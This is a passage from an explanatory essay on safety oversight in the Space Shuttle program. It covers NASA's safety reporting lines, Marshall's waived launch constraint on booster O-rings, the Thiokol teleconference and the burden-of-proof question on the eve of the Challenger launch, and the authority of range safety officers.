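At NASA in the 1980s, many of the people who checked the space shuttle for safety worked for the managers who built it or prepared it for launch, whereas the Australian committee was at least independent of the British program it was checking. On 28 January 1986, hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the shuttle Challenger's two booster rockets, causing the shuttle to break up 73 seconds after launch and killing all seven people on board.

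The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, led by former secretary of state William Rogers, heard many hours of testimony before its members noticed that no witness had mentioned NASA's safety staff. Nobody had invited a safety representative to the teleconference on the eve of the launch, when engineers argued over whether it was too cold to fly, and none belonged to the team that managed the countdown. According to the commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* (1986), the absence of safety staff had a lot to do with where NASA had placed its safety offices within the agency and how few people it had left in them.

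### Following the lines upward

The shuttle program had four levels. Level I was NASA headquarters in Washington, where Jesse Moore ran space flight. Level II was the program office at Johnson Space Center in Houston, under Arnold Aldrich. At Level III, each center had project offices for its own hardware. Lawrence Mulloy managed the boosters at Marshall Space Flight Center in Alabama. Level IV was the contractors, including Morton Thiokol, which built the booster motors in Utah.

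The organization chart of an urgent weapons or space program lets a reader trace the line from each safety office up to the first person who can overrule it. The reader also needs to know what that person has to deliver, how many staff the office has and whether they know the hardware.

| Place | Job in the shuttle program | Whom the safety staff answered to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Headquarters | Overall direction | The chief engineer | Almost nobody worked on the shuttle |
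| Johnson | Running the program | Their own safety director | No expertise on Marshall's hardware |
| Marshall | Boosters and other propulsion | For quality staff, the director who oversaw the hardware's development | Little independence, and a shrinking staff |
| Kennedy | Preparing and launching the shuttle | Mostly the supervisors who prepared it | Little independence |

The chief engineer, Milton Silveira, had overall responsibility for safety throughout the agency and a staff of 20. One staff member spent 25% of his time on the shuttle's reliability and quality, and another spent 10%.

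The safety engineers at Johnson in Houston were numerous and independent of the people who built the boosters, but they knew too little about the boosters to challenge Marshall in Alabama. Marshall's quality staff had the booster data but were less independent. Their chief, Wiley Bunn, reported to James Kingsbury, the director of science and engineering, so Bunn would often have been objecting to the work of his own boss's engineers.

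Kingsbury himself told Mulloy in September 1985 that the boosters' seals needed priority attention. But if a quality chief can object only when his boss is sympathetic, his objections add little to what the boss would have done anyway.

At Kennedy Space Center in Florida, an inspector who held up a shuttle's assembly was usually delaying his own supervisor's work. The contract for that work also rewarded speed and economy much more than care. According to the House Committee on Science and Technology's *Investigation of the Challenger Accident* (1986), the contractor could earn up to 14% of the contract's value for low costs and successful flights, but no more than 1% for everything else NASA wanted to reward, including the contractor's safety record.

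Thiokol's contract paid strictly according to cost, with penalties for late delivery or an accident caused by its boosters. At the time of the Challenger launch, the company stood to receive a fee of about $75 million. It was also paying for its own work on better seals. *The Challenger Accident*, a chapter of NASA's history of Marshall, explains that Thiokol could have asked for more money only by submitting a change request, and so admitting that its design had failed. Its task force on the seals had five full-time engineers, out of 2,500 at the company.

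### What NASA lost after Apollo

During the Moon landings, NASA ran an extensive safety program in which several offices checked the same things. The part of this program most independent of NASA's managers was the Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel, which Congress created after the Apollo fire of 1967. But up to four of the panel's nine members could come from NASA, the agency's chief engineer was automatically a member, and NASA employees did the panel's staff work.

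The law required the panel to review the studies and plans "referred to it", so NASA partly decided what the panel examined. The panel began reviewing the shuttle in 1971 and by 1974 had turned toward broader management questions. After the shuttle started flying, the panel studied subjects including tires, brakes, spare parts and booster nozzles. The Rogers Commission found no sign that it had ever examined the details of the booster joints.

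A second panel, the Space Shuttle Crew Safety Panel, dealt more directly with the hardware. NASA set it up in 1974 with ten members from Johnson and one each from Marshall, Kennedy, the Air Force and NASA's center at Edwards Air Force Base. It met 24 times in its first five years to discuss subjects such as how a crew could abort a mission. It could only make recommendations to the program's control board, but it brought engineers, managers and astronauts together.

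NASA had expected to need the crew panel only until the shuttle finished its test flights, but the panel had effectively stopped working by 1980, the year before the first flight. When its chairman retired in 1981, NASA merged it with another group that took on none of its members or duties.

After the fourth flight, in 1982, NASA declared the shuttle "operational" and assumed that routine flights would need less safety work. The commissioners thought they needed more, because more flights meant more hardware to prepare and more faults to track, and each fault had to be understood before the next launch. When Challenger took off, NASA had not finished assessing a serious brake failure and further damage to the booster seals from the previous mission.

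By 1986 NASA had about 500 safety and quality professionals, 71% fewer than in 1970. That implies a 1970 staff of

500 ÷ 0.29 ≈ 1,700.

NASA's whole workforce had also shrunk, but only by about 39%, from 36,000 to 22,000. The comparison somewhat exaggerates the loss of inspection, because contractors and Defense Department inspectors had taken over part of the work. Some contractors had expanded their own inspection. At Rocketdyne, which built the shuttle's main engines, quality staff had grown to nearly 40% of the manufacturing workforce.

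NASA told Congress that despite the cuts it had not missed any quality checks that might have contributed to the accident. The House Committee on Science and Technology rejected this claim. A quality representative at Thiokol had checked off tests of how temperature affected the seals that nobody had performed.

### The reports that stopped going to Houston

Until March 1983, Marshall had to tell Level II about every problem with flight-critical hardware, along with any trends and the action it had taken. Level II then narrowed the rule to problems with hardware that several projects shared, or with the places where one project's hardware met another's, so the rule no longer covered a joint inside a booster.

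Martin Raines, the safety director at Johnson, made the proposal. He said after the accident that he had wanted to streamline a system that was not productive once the shuttle was operational. He had some reason to worry about paperwork. Shuttle managers told congressional staff that they were copied on so many memos that they could easily miss an important one.

But Raines's solution cut his own office off from Marshall's problem reports. In 1984 and 1985, Marshall sent Johnson one copy of each monthly report, which went to an engineer in the flight control division. Neither Aldrich's office nor anyone in the safety directorate was on the distribution list. A safety contractor at Johnson received counts of open problems but no descriptions of them. Johnson's safety staff already lacked expertise on the boosters, and the reports might have helped them acquire some.

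### The constraint after mission 51-B

Marshall still had a formal way to ground a shuttle, called a launch constraint. This was a recorded safety problem that, at least on paper, barred launch until someone resolved or waived it. Mulloy imposed one in July 1985, after an alarming discovery in a booster from mission 51-B, flown that April.

Each booster was built from steel segments, with two rubber O-rings sealing each joint. The second ring was a backup for the first, and putty shielded both from the burning propellant. The designers had not expected hot gas to reach the rings. When it began to erode them, Marshall and Thiokol calculated how much erosion a ring could survive and kept flying the boosters.

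The damage on 51-B was in a nozzle joint, near the exhaust. The first ring never sealed and lost 0.171 inches to erosion, when engineers had expected at most 0.070. Gas also eroded the second ring for the first time, removing 0.032 inches, eight times the expected maximum.

Marshall's written definition of a launch constraint, from 1980, included every open problem with critical hardware until engineers had fixed it or had good enough reason to conclude that it "will not occur" on the next flight. By that definition, the erosion that Marshall was tracking in the field joints, which connected the main segments, should also have been a constraint. Marshall's report on these joints, one of which failed on Challenger, listed no constraints.

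The written definition of a constraint depended on whether the problem would happen again, but Mulloy described a looser test to the commission. To him, a constraint meant that he had to present the latest damage at the flight readiness review, the series of meetings that cleared each launch, and show that it was still within NASA's experience. The problem could keep happening as long as it did not get worse in some new way.

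Shuttles flew six missions between the constraint and the Challenger accident, and on five of them gas damaged or got past an O-ring in a nozzle joint. Mulloy waived the constraint each time. When Rogers asked Mulloy whether he had ultimate responsibility for waiving it, Mulloy said yes.

NASA's rules required project managers, engineers and quality staff to review and approve each waiver, according to *The Challenger Accident*, so Mulloy was not supposed to act alone. At Marshall, however, the engineers and the quality staff both answered to Kingsbury. The deputy director of Marshall's safety office testified that no second set of "eyes" had been available to question the waiver.

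Mulloy had a technical reason for lifting the constraint. Before a launch, technicians pumped gas between the two rings to check that they would hold. Engineers concluded that on 51-B the test pressure of 100 pounds per square inch had been too low, so the putty had held the gas and hidden a bad ring. At 200 pounds the gas would always blow through the putty, and a ring that passed the test would at least be able to seal. A computer model from Thiokol also suggested that gas was unlikely to burn through a sealed ring.

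This was a real argument about the nozzle joint, but it relied on the same kind of analysis that had just failed. Sally Ride, an astronaut on the commission, asked Mulloy why anyone should trust the erosion estimates for the field joints if 51-B had shown that those for the nozzle joint were wrong. Mulloy replied that the field joints were already tested at the higher pressure. Two years later he told an interviewer that accepting the damage on 51-B may have been the fatal engineering error.

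### Did the waivers break the rules?

Inside NASA, a launch constraint guaranteed an extra review but did not halt flights, and a waiver was a signed record that the review had taken place. The waivers angered the commissioners, and many people took them as proof that Marshall had ignored its own rules. The sociologist Diane Vaughan (2004), in *Theorizing disaster*, argues that this was a misunderstanding. She began her research expecting to find misconduct and changed her mind when she read NASA's procedures.

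NASA staff gave the House committee a similar explanation and said that "launch constraint" was perhaps a poor choice of words. The committee found that managers at different levels disagreed about what a constraint was and how to waive one.

Vaughan's account clears Mulloy of secretly evading the rule, but it makes the rule look weaker. If a manager who wants to fly can satisfy a constraint by reviewing his own reasons for flying, the constraint can usefully prompt him to reconsider, but it will not stop him if he reaches the same conclusion.

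Marshall did break one NASA rule, which required project offices to report launch constraints to Level II. It never reported this constraint, and Aldrich in Houston and Moore in Washington did not know it existed. Several Thiokol engineers and managers said they hadn't known either, although the company's letters cited the number of the record that contained it.

It is hard to say how much the missing report mattered. The House committee thought it probably made little difference, because senior managers already knew about the erosion. Marshall and Thiokol had given headquarters a detailed briefing on it in August 1985, and the Rogers Commission concluded that this briefing should have led to action before the next flight. But the briefing had ended by advising that it was safe to keep flying. Moore would have had more reason to question that advice if he had known that Marshall had formally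 classed one of the problems as a bar to launch.

The last part of the safeguard failed because of a clerical mistake. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problems in its tracking system, although the company was still looking for a solution. When Rogers asked Brian Russell, the Thiokol manager who had drafted the request, why he would do that, Russell said, "Because I was asked to do it." He understood that Kingsbury wanted old problems off the list.

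Mulloy and his deputy for the motors, Lawrence Wear, testified that they had turned the request down. The staff who ran the tracking system entered it anyway, and on 23 January 1986, five days before the launch, they marked the problem closed. At readiness reviews, a quality representative normally warned managers about any open problem. He gave no warning about the O-rings for Challenger because the system no longer listed the problem as open. The Rogers Commission recorded that Mulloy maintained the constraint was still in force and that he had waived it, but that he acknowledged no project signature would show this.

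### Dependent insiders and uninformed outsiders

NASA had safety staff inside the program and an advisory panel outside it, but for years neither stopped the flights despite the damage to the seals. Vaughan attributes this to how both groups got their information.

NASA's internal safety staff relied on the engineers whose work they checked, and saw measurements only after those engineers had interpreted them. At Marshall and Kennedy, they also depended on the engineers' organizations for their positions. As a case moved up through the readiness reviews, thick packages of charts and a day of argument were cut to two pages and ten minutes. By then most of the doubts no longer appeared in the material, so reviewers at the top saw little to object to.

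The outside panel had no supervisor at Marshall, but it visited only occasionally and could not inspect everything. It heard about a problem if NASA's engineers considered it serious. The engineers had decided that O-ring erosion was an acceptable risk, so nobody brought it to the panel. More than 700 other shuttle parts had the same criticality rating as the boosters, and an outsider had no obvious reason to single out the boosters.

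Vaughan calls the gradual acceptance of the damage the "normalization of deviance". Each time the O-rings came back eroded, engineers studied them, explained the erosion and judged it acceptable, and the next successful flight seemed to confirm the judgment. She found that the engineers and managers had usually agreed on this, which makes the problem harder to solve, because a rule that protects dissenters does not help much before anyone dissents.

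### Would more power have helped?

There is a good case that it would not have. Bunn's staff had the records of O-ring damage but did not study the trend. During the first nine shuttle flights, inspectors found damage to a field joint's O-rings only once. From the tenth flight to the twenty-fifth, Challenger's last, more than half the missions had such damage. "The data just jumps off the page at you," Bunn admitted afterward, but the trend was visible only if someone had compiled the records.

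His staff also mislabeled the field joint. In December 1982 Marshall had moved it from Criticality 1R, the rating for hardware with a backup, to Criticality 1, because tests had shown that the second ring might not seal. Most of the problem reports kept the old rating, which could have led a manager to believe wrongly that the joint had a backup. The tracking system still showed the wrong rating five weeks after the accident. Bunn called this "a sheer quality escape", NASA's phrase for a fault that inspection should have caught.

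The House Committee on Science and Technology blamed the accident mainly on years of poor technical decisions. It argued that information about the joints had reached every level of management, but nobody had understood how serious the problem was. *The Challenger Accident* is more sympathetic to Marshall but agrees that the center's engineers sincerely believed the joints were safe. If they all made the same mistake, a quality office with a veto would probably have approved the same flights.

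This objection is largely right about Bunn's office in 1985, since the office could not have vetoed a launch over a trend it had not noticed. But the lack of analysis was partly an organizational problem. Marshall's quality staff was shrinking while the number of flights grew, and time for spotting trends is easy to cut when inspections are due.

A better analysis would also have needed to reach someone who might act on it. The nozzle joints had trouble on 12% of flights when technicians tested them at 50 pounds per square inch, on 56% at 100 pounds and on 88% at 200 pounds. Holes in the putty explained the pattern by letting jets of hot gas reach the rings. Mulloy and Russell both testified that they had known the higher pressure could make the erosion worse. They accepted that risk to make sure the rings could seal. They would have learned little from a chart of the trend, but it might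 have alarmed Moore or Silveira, who did not have their stake in the design.

Silveira, the official responsible for safety across NASA, said after the accident that if he had known in 1982 that the seal on every booster had no reliable backup, he would have insisted on a design change at once. That is easy to say in hindsight, and Level I had approved the new rating. Still, he had not learned of the problem, and with only a third of one employee's time to follow the whole shuttle, he had little chance of finding out for himself.

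Without a change in the reporting lines, Bunn would have taken even a good analysis to Kingsbury and Mulloy, who could have disregarded it and continued flying.

### The new safety office

The Rogers Commission recommended a separate safety office whose head would report directly to NASA's administrator. The administrator created the post on 8 July 1986 and later gave it to George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta. In a 1987 progress report, NASA said it had abolished the chief engineer's office and moved the safety work to Rodney. At Marshall and Kennedy, it had taken the quality staff out of the engineering organizations and combined them with the safety staff. Each center had a new safety director who reported to the head of the center, so an objection to a booster no longer had to go through the person in charge of developing it.

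To improve the flow of information, NASA also planned a shared database so that each center could see the others' problem reports, and a separate channel through which employees and contractors could report a hazard if their managers weren't responding. Astronauts took some of the senior safety jobs, and one of them, Bryan O'Connor, chaired a new flight safety panel. The safety offices would have a say in contractors' award fees.

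NASA had 500 safety and quality staff in 1986, and the number was due to rise by about 24% in 1987 and 35% in 1988. Even if the second increase was applied on top of the first, the total would have reached only about 840, half the number in 1970.

The House committee wanted Rodney to have the power to stop a flight at a readiness review, and even to halt mission planning if pressure to fly more often was affecting safety. It complained that NASA had not made clear what his office would do. The shuttle's main contractors supported the new office but wanted responsibility for making changes to stay with themselves and the project offices. NASA described Rodney's work mostly as setting policy, assessing risks, auditing and reporting problems.

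The clearest gain was that Rodney could take a warning straight to the administrator. His position was weakest at the centers, where the safety directors worked for center heads who were still responsible for delivering hardware.

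## Who has to prove the case: the Challenger launch decision

No safety officer took part in the teleconference on the eve of Challenger's launch, but the managers of Thiokol, the booster contractor, were on the line and could have stopped the launch. Their engineers warned that the next morning would be too cold for the O-rings in the boosters' joints, and that evening the company advised NASA to wait. The managers withdrew the advice before midnight. One of them later explained that they had been trying to prove the motor would not work but had been unable to.

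### Why cold slows a seal

The booster segments fitted together like a tongue in a groove, and each joint had two O-rings, about a quarter of an inch thick, to seal the gap. The leak test before launch pushed the first ring to the wrong side of its channel. When the motor lit, gas pressure had to push the ring 20 or 30 thousandths of an inch back across the channel and squeeze it into the gap.

The first ring had to seal very quickly because the rising pressure bulged the casing and bent the joint open, which engineers called joint rotation. If the first ring had not sealed by then, the second might no longer be touching the metal. In August 1985 Thiokol's Brian Russell told Marshall that the second ring would seal during the first 0.17 seconds after ignition. It was less likely to seal from 0.17 to 0.33 seconds, and had only a slight chance from 0.33 to 0.6 seconds.

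Cold made the rings harder and slightly smaller, and it thickened the grease around them. Roger Boisjoly, Thiokol's O-ring expert, compared a cold ring to a brick someone was trying to shove into a crack, and a warm one to a sponge. In bench tests in June 1985, Thiokol had compressed rings and then released the load to see how well they sprang back. *The Challenger Accident* gives the results. At 100°F a ring kept contact with the metal. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, four times as long as the whole period Russell described. At 50°F it still had not recovered after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

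Shuttles had flown safely at 75°F, so the bench tests couldn't predict when a joint would leak, but they were good evidence that a cold O-ring responded more slowly.

### The advice to wait

NASA was the first to ask about the cold. High winds had postponed the launch on 27 January 1986, and at about 1 p.m. Lawrence Wear, who managed the motors for Marshall, asked a Thiokol colleague whether the company was worried about the cold forecast for the next day. Thiokol's engineers in Utah met that afternoon and concluded that they were worried. Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at Kennedy Space Center, obtained a forecast of 26°F for the planned 9:38 a.m. launch. He asked the engineers to recommend a launch temperature and said the decision should be an engineering one, not a management one.

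After a first call at 5:45 p.m., Judson Lovingood, the deputy manager of Marshall's shuttle projects, believed Thiokol wanted a delay. He told his boss, Stanley Reinartz, that NASA should not launch if Thiokol persisted, and suggested alerting Arnold Aldrich, the program manager in Houston. Reinartz thought Thiokol had only raised questions. He told the Rogers Commission that the decision not to take the matter to Aldrich was his.

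The main call began at 8:45 p.m. and linked 16 people from Marshall and 18 from Thiokol, in Alabama, Florida and Utah. Boisjoly relied mostly on evidence from mission 51-C, which had flown a year earlier with its O-rings at about 53°F, the coldest yet. In one joint on each booster, gas had got past the first ring and blackened the grease behind it, over arcs of 80 and 110 degrees. Someone objected that gas had also got past a ring at 75°F, on mission 61-A. Boisjoly replied that those marks were smaller and less black. When someone asked him to quantify his concern, he said he couldn't.

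Robert Lund, Thiokol's vice president for engineering, then recommended not launching with the O-rings below 53°F. Joe Kilminster, the vice president in charge of the booster program, said he could not recommend a launch against the engineers' advice.

George Hardy, Marshall's deputy director of science and engineering, said he was appalled. Reinartz thought the motor was qualified to operate from 40 to 90°F. Lawrence Mulloy, the booster manager, objected that NASA had no launch rule for joint temperature and that Thiokol was proposing one the night before a launch. "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" he reportedly asked. Mulloy later said the quotation left out his argument that a 53-degree rule might delay launches until spring. Another Marshall manager thought the mornings would be warm enough by Thursday, two days later.

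Marshall also had a technical case. Its managers believed the motor's pressure would force even a cold ring into place, and if it didn't, gas would reach the second ring and seal it before the joint opened. They cited two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, although Mulloy later told the commission that these used a test device rather than a real joint.

McDonald worried more about launching below 40°F than about Marshall's objection to the 53°F minimum. Mulloy told him that the 40-degree limit applied to the average temperature of the propellant, which was about 55°F. McDonald called this reading "asinine". That much propellant would cool only a few degrees in several hours at 100 below zero, so the limit as Mulloy read it did nothing to protect the seals.

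### Half an hour off the line

Hardy was appalled by Thiokol's advice to wait, but said he would not recommend launching over the company's objection. Kilminster asked for five minutes to talk privately, and the Utah group, still advising against launch, muted its line for about half an hour. McDonald first testified that NASA had directed the company to reassess its data, but later said he wasn't sure. Mulloy denied that NASA had done so.

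Jerald Mason, the most senior Thiokol manager in the room, said they had to make a management decision. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, kept arguing. Thompson sketched the joint on a pad in front of the managers, and Boisjoly showed them photographs of the soot. Both stopped when they saw they were not persuading the managers. According to Boisjoly, no engineer spoke in favor of launching. Mason then told Lund to "take off your engineering hat and put on your management hat". Mason, Lund, Kilminster and Calvin Wiggins, all vice presidents, made the final decision without the engineers.

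They relied partly on tests in which an O-ring had still sealed with 0.125 inches cut out of it. The worst erosion in a field joint had been 0.053 inches. This gave them a margin of

0.125 ÷ 0.053 ≈ 2.4.

That margin applied to a ring that had lost rubber. The cutting tests did not address the engineers' concern that the ring would move too slowly. The managers also argued that the second ring would seal if the first did not, but NASA had formally stopped counting on it as a backup three years earlier.

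At about 11 p.m., Kilminster came back on the line, said the data were inconclusive and recommended launching. Reinartz asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. Hardy asked for the recommendation in writing.

When Rogers asked Lund why he had changed his mind, Lund described a change in the burden of proof. At earlier reviews, Thiokol had always had to show that its motors were ready. This time, he said, "We had to prove to them that we weren't ready." Boisjoly and McDonald remembered the call the same way. Mulloy denied that Marshall had asked for any such proof. In his view, Marshall had questioned a weak argument, as it would have at any review.

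Both accounts may be sincere, because Thiokol had already certified the boosters on 9 January. By then, Marshall saw flying as the settled plan and thought anyone who wanted to change it needed a good reason. Thiokol's engineers saw the cold as a new condition that the January certificate did not cover. Nobody on the call seems to have asked which of these starting points applied.

### Who could have refused

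Thiokol's managers could, in practice, veto the launch. Hardy had said he would not go against them, and William Lucas, Marshall's director, testified that he could not recall the center ever knowingly overriding a contractor's decision on whether to launch. If Kilminster had come back on the line and repeated the recommendation to wait, Marshall would very probably have had to ask for a delay.

Their veto was vulnerable because NASA was their customer. *The Challenger Accident* points out that NASA was then looking for a second company to make the motors and had issued the bidding rules a month earlier. McDonald had been at Marshall the week before the call, negotiating a later contract. The Rogers Commission concluded that the managers had reversed themselves, at Marshall's urging, to accommodate a major customer. Mason said Marshall's remarks had made little difference to him, and he and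 Lund remembered the private meeting as a calm discussion of engineering. The record doesn't show how much the commercial pressure influenced each of the four.

The engineers could only advise. Boisjoly thought the decision was wrong, but he told the commission that managers had the right to decide after hearing an engineer's views.

McDonald went further and refused to sign the approval. As Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, he believed he would be expected to sign, and he told Mulloy that the approval would have to come from Utah. Kilminster signed it there and faxed it at about 11:45 p.m. McDonald later told the Rogers Commission that nobody had overruled him, since he had chosen not to sign. That is accurate, but his refusal could not stop the launch because his boss could sign instead. According to Mulloy, Kilminster normally signed such papers anyway.

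After the call, McDonald gave Reinartz and Mulloy three reasons to cancel: the cold O-rings, ice on the launch pad, and seas so rough that the ships sent to recover the boosters were heading for shore. He said he would not want to explain the launch to a board of inquiry. They told him these were not his problems, but they would pass on his concerns in an advisory capacity.

### What the flight record could prove

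The debate that night focused mainly on two flights, 51-C and 61-A. Nobody compared temperature with damage across all 24 previous flights. The Rogers Commission made that comparison after the accident.

Its first graph showed only the seven flights with damaged O-rings in their field joints, at temperatures of 53, 57, 58, 63, 70, 70 and 75°F. Four were cold and three were warm, so cold does not appear to matter much.

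The second graph added the flights without damage, all of which were at 66°F or above. Cold flights now had damage four times out of four, and warm flights three times out of 20, or 15%. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would be a random selection from the 24. The chance that all four would be among the seven with damage is

(7 × 6 × 5 × 4) ÷ (24 × 23 × 22 × 21) ≈ 1 in 300.

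The pattern holds among the 15 flights after NASA raised the pressure of the leak test in early 1984. This matters because the higher pressure made holes in the protective putty more likely, and all four cold flights came after the change. The pattern becomes much weaker if the comparison also includes the nozzle joints, which were often damaged in warm weather.

| Flights and joints compared | Damaged at 63°F or below | Damaged at 66°F or above | Chance of all cold flights having damage if temperature made no difference |
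|---|---|---|---|
| All 24 flights, field joints | 4 of 4 | 3 of 20 | About 1 in 300 |
| The 15 flights after the leak test changed, field joints | 4 of 4 | 2 of 11 | About 1 in 90 |
| All 24 flights, field and nozzle joints | 4 of 4 | 10 of 20 | About 1 in 11 |

These odds make the evidence look somewhat stronger than it was, because the dividing line between cold and warm was chosen after seeing the results. The result of one of the 20 warm flights is also uncertain because its boosters sank. Still, the engineers could have made a good case that cold made damage to the field joints more likely. According to *The Challenger Accident*, Thiokol and Marshall confused the matter that night by combining the data for field and nozzle joints, although damage to the nozzle joints depended on the leak test and not on temperature.

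A better graph would not have proved that Challenger's seals would fail. Joint temperatures on all the earlier flights were between 53 and 81°F, and the commission put Challenger's at 31°F, 22 degrees below the coldest. Nobody could predict from those flights what would happen that far below their range, and none of them had been lost to a leaking joint.

Richard Feynman, a physicist on the Rogers Commission, pointed out to Boisjoly that any proof that all the seals would fail would have been wrong. Five of Challenger's six field joints held. The commission traced the accident to the sixth, between the two lowest segments of the right booster.

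Proving that the launch was safe would have been just as hard. The coldest test of the rings and putty together that Mulloy could name was at 40°F, and the engineers had smoothed that motor's putty by hand. On this evidence, the launch had to be delayed if Marshall was required to show that the joints would seal at 26°F, but it could go ahead if Thiokol was required to show that they would not.

### Ice on the launch tower

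The next morning another contractor, Rockwell, raised a different hazard. Crews had left water running overnight to keep the launch tower's pipes from freezing, and wind and cold had covered much of the tower in ice. Rockwell had built the orbiter, the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, and feared that ice would strike the orbiter's heat-resistant tiles at ignition.

Rocco Petrone, the president of Rockwell's shuttle division, told his managers in Florida to make sure NASA understood that Rockwell thought launching was unsafe. At a 9 a.m. meeting, one of them, Robert Glaysher, said that Rockwell could not assure NASA that it was safe to fly. NASA's engineers had calculated that falling ice would miss the orbiter even if the wind rose from 10 to 15 knots. Aldrich asked for opinions, and three NASA managers recommended going ahead. Aldrich remembered that Glaysher declined to give unqualified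 approval but did not ask him to stop the launch. He approved the launch, subject to a last inspection of the ice.

"We cannot assure you it is safe" is a refusal when the program must prove safety, but only a caution when the objector must prove danger. NASA normally asked Rockwell to prove that a launch was safe. John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, said he had told NASA that the company could not do so for Challenger.

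The Rogers Commission found Rockwell's advice ambiguous and noted that the company made no further objection between the meeting and Challenger's launch at 11:38 a.m. It also criticized NASA for apparently requiring a contractor to prove that a launch was unsafe. The ice did not cause the accident, so nobody knows whether Rockwell was right about the tiles. But Petrone's message was much clearer than the one Aldrich heard, and a plain "no" would at least have forced Aldrich to overrule it openly.

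### Would a safety officer have used a veto?

The Rogers Commission blamed a flawed decision process in which the people with the final say did not know about the argument over the seals. The Commission thought these officials would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. Aldrich, his superior Jesse Moore, and launch director Gene Thomas all testified that they had not heard of Thiokol's objections. Thomas said he would not have launched below 53°F if he had known. On this account, a safety officer who knew the facts and had a veto would have used it.

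That testimony came after seven people had died, and what Lucas did that morning suggests a less certain answer. At about 5 a.m. he learned that some people at Thiokol had at first advised against launching below 53°F. He also saw Kilminster's signed approval, which satisfied him. A safety officer with only that information might well have let the launch go ahead too. An officer on the call the night before would have heard Lund's recommendation directly, and could have accepted it before the Thiokol managers began to reconsider it.

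*The Challenger Accident* rejects the commission's emphasis on bad communication. It argues that Marshall's staff told their superiors what they sincerely believed about the joints, did not foresee the accident and "could not have prevented it". If that is right, a Marshall safety officer would probably have approved the launch too.

This is too strong, given the chapter's own evidence. Ben Powers, a Marshall engineer, told his boss and the boosters' chief engineer that he agreed with Thiokol completely and that it was too cold to launch. Neither passed this on to Hardy, who was asking his senior advisers not to let him make "a dumb mistake". Powers felt he could not go over his boss's head. A safety officer with a veto would have given him someone else to tell. Marshall could also have prevented the launch by accepting Thiokol's first recommendation, which required no new insight.

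Diane Vaughan's explanation is the strongest challenge to the idea of a veto. In her view, the managers were following NASA's rules, and the "normalization of deviance" had already led them to accept damaged seals. The Rogers Commission also accepted that NASA had followed its review process for this flight in a procedural sense.

Two smaller events support Vaughan. Late that night Mulloy phoned Aldrich to warn him that the recovery ships would be out of position and that NASA might lose parachutes and other hardware, which McDonald remembered as worth close to $1 million. Managers had to discuss the weather in the recovery area because it was outside a written launch limit, even though that limit was only advisory. Mulloy did not mention the O-rings, because there was no such limit for the joints. The next morning an inspection crew measured surface temperatures of about 8°F near the bottom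 of the right booster and about 25°F on the left one. The crew did not report the readings, because there was no launch limit for surface temperature either. A safety officer trained in the same system might also have looked for a rule that the launch would break and found none.

But Vaughan's account explains why Marshall accepted familiar damage better than why it accepted the cold. Mulloy had justified earlier flights by saying the erosion was within NASA's experience. A launch at 26°F was far outside that experience, so an officer could have refused it by Marshall's own standard.

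Thiokol's four vice presidents had a veto that night, and their decision is the closest thing to a test of what a safety officer's veto would have done. They had heard the engineers' full case, but they gave way once they accepted the task of proving that the motor would fail. A NASA safety officer would have had no contract to protect, but would have faced the same demand for proof. If Marshall had instead had to show that the joints would seal, the officer could have refused because nobody had tested a complete joint at that temperature.

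## Setting the stopping rule in advance: range safety officers

After Challenger broke up, its two boosters flew on uncontrolled. The range safety officer at Cape Canaveral ordered them destroyed before they could threaten anyone below, according to Academic.ru's *Range Safety Officer*. A range safety officer watches each rocket that leaves the range and can destroy it in flight without asking its builders or funders. No other safety official in these programs has had such a clear power to stop. But the power covers only the danger of where a rocket might come down, so it did not apply to the argument over cold O-rings the night before the launch.

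### Two stray rockets in May 1947

After the Second World War, the US Army tested German V-2 rockets at White Sands Proving Ground in New Mexico. On 15 May 1947, one came down three miles from Alamogordo, a town of 5,000 people. Two weeks later, another crossed the border into Mexico and hit the ground about four miles from the center of Ciudad Juárez, leaving a crater 24 feet deep. Nobody was hurt. Time's *Safety Man*, a profile of the White Sands flight safety officer Herbert Karsch, traces his job to these accidents.

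White Eagle Aerospace's *Errant Arrow* identifies the second rocket as a Hermes II, an experimental missile launched at about 7:30 p.m. on 29 May. It was supposed to tilt north but tilted south because someone had wired its guidance system backwards. The range safety officer had "both the authority and responsibility" to destroy it, but Space Coast Daily's *Bumper 8 V2 Rocket Was First Launch From Cape Canaveral in 1950*, which reprints a NASA history, confirms that the officer did not do so.

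*Time* suggests that White Sands had no proper system for stopping stray rockets until after the crash, when its commanders told Karsch to devise one. Both accounts may be right, since an officer could have had the power to destroy the Hermes II but no agreed way to tell when to use it.

Karsch put two observers at telescopes, one to track the rocket east-west and the other north-south. Each looked through a screen marked with curved lines. If the rocket crossed a line, it was likely to leave the range, and Karsch could cut off its fuel by radio. In a bad case, he could send a second signal to blow off the rocket's nose. He later got an "Impact Predictor", a computer that used the telescopes' readings to calculate where the rocket would hit.

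The military had its own reasons for wanting to stop stray missiles. In 1948 Mexico's president refused to let missiles fly over Baja California, which ruled out a planned range in California. Spaceline's *History of Cape Canaveral Chapter 2* attributes his refusal largely to the Juárez crash. Britain was willing to allow flights over the Bahamas, so the new range went to Cape Canaveral in Florida.

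### Whom the officer answers to

The Air Force ran range safety at the Cape from the first launch in 1950, and the Space Force runs it today. Space Systems Command (2022), the part of the Space Force that operates the ranges in Florida and California, defines the job in an instruction on range safety. Under that instruction, the mission flight control officer at the console is "directly responsible" to the range commander and is the "sole decision-making authority" on destroying a rocket by ground command.

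Other people write the rules that the officer applies. The range's safety office drafts them with the rocket's owner, and the range commander approves them. The head of that office advises the commander, enforces the range's safety program and can waive requirements that do not affect public safety. The officer at the console trains in simulations that include sending the destruct command. To prevent leaks, nobody may listen to the officer's communications circuit without the safety chief's approval.

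The officer can also hold the countdown if the range's tracking or destruct equipment does not meet the launch rules. Every rocket's owner must give range safety staff a way to interrupt the firing sequence.

Rocket owners have to pay the range for safety support, so it depends on them for money. But a company that dislikes a ruling cannot easily launch elsewhere, because there are few other sites. The range is less separate from the Space Force's own missions. Space Systems Command both runs the ranges and buys rockets and launch services, so the range commander and the managers of those programs have the same superior.

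### NASA's request for a waiver

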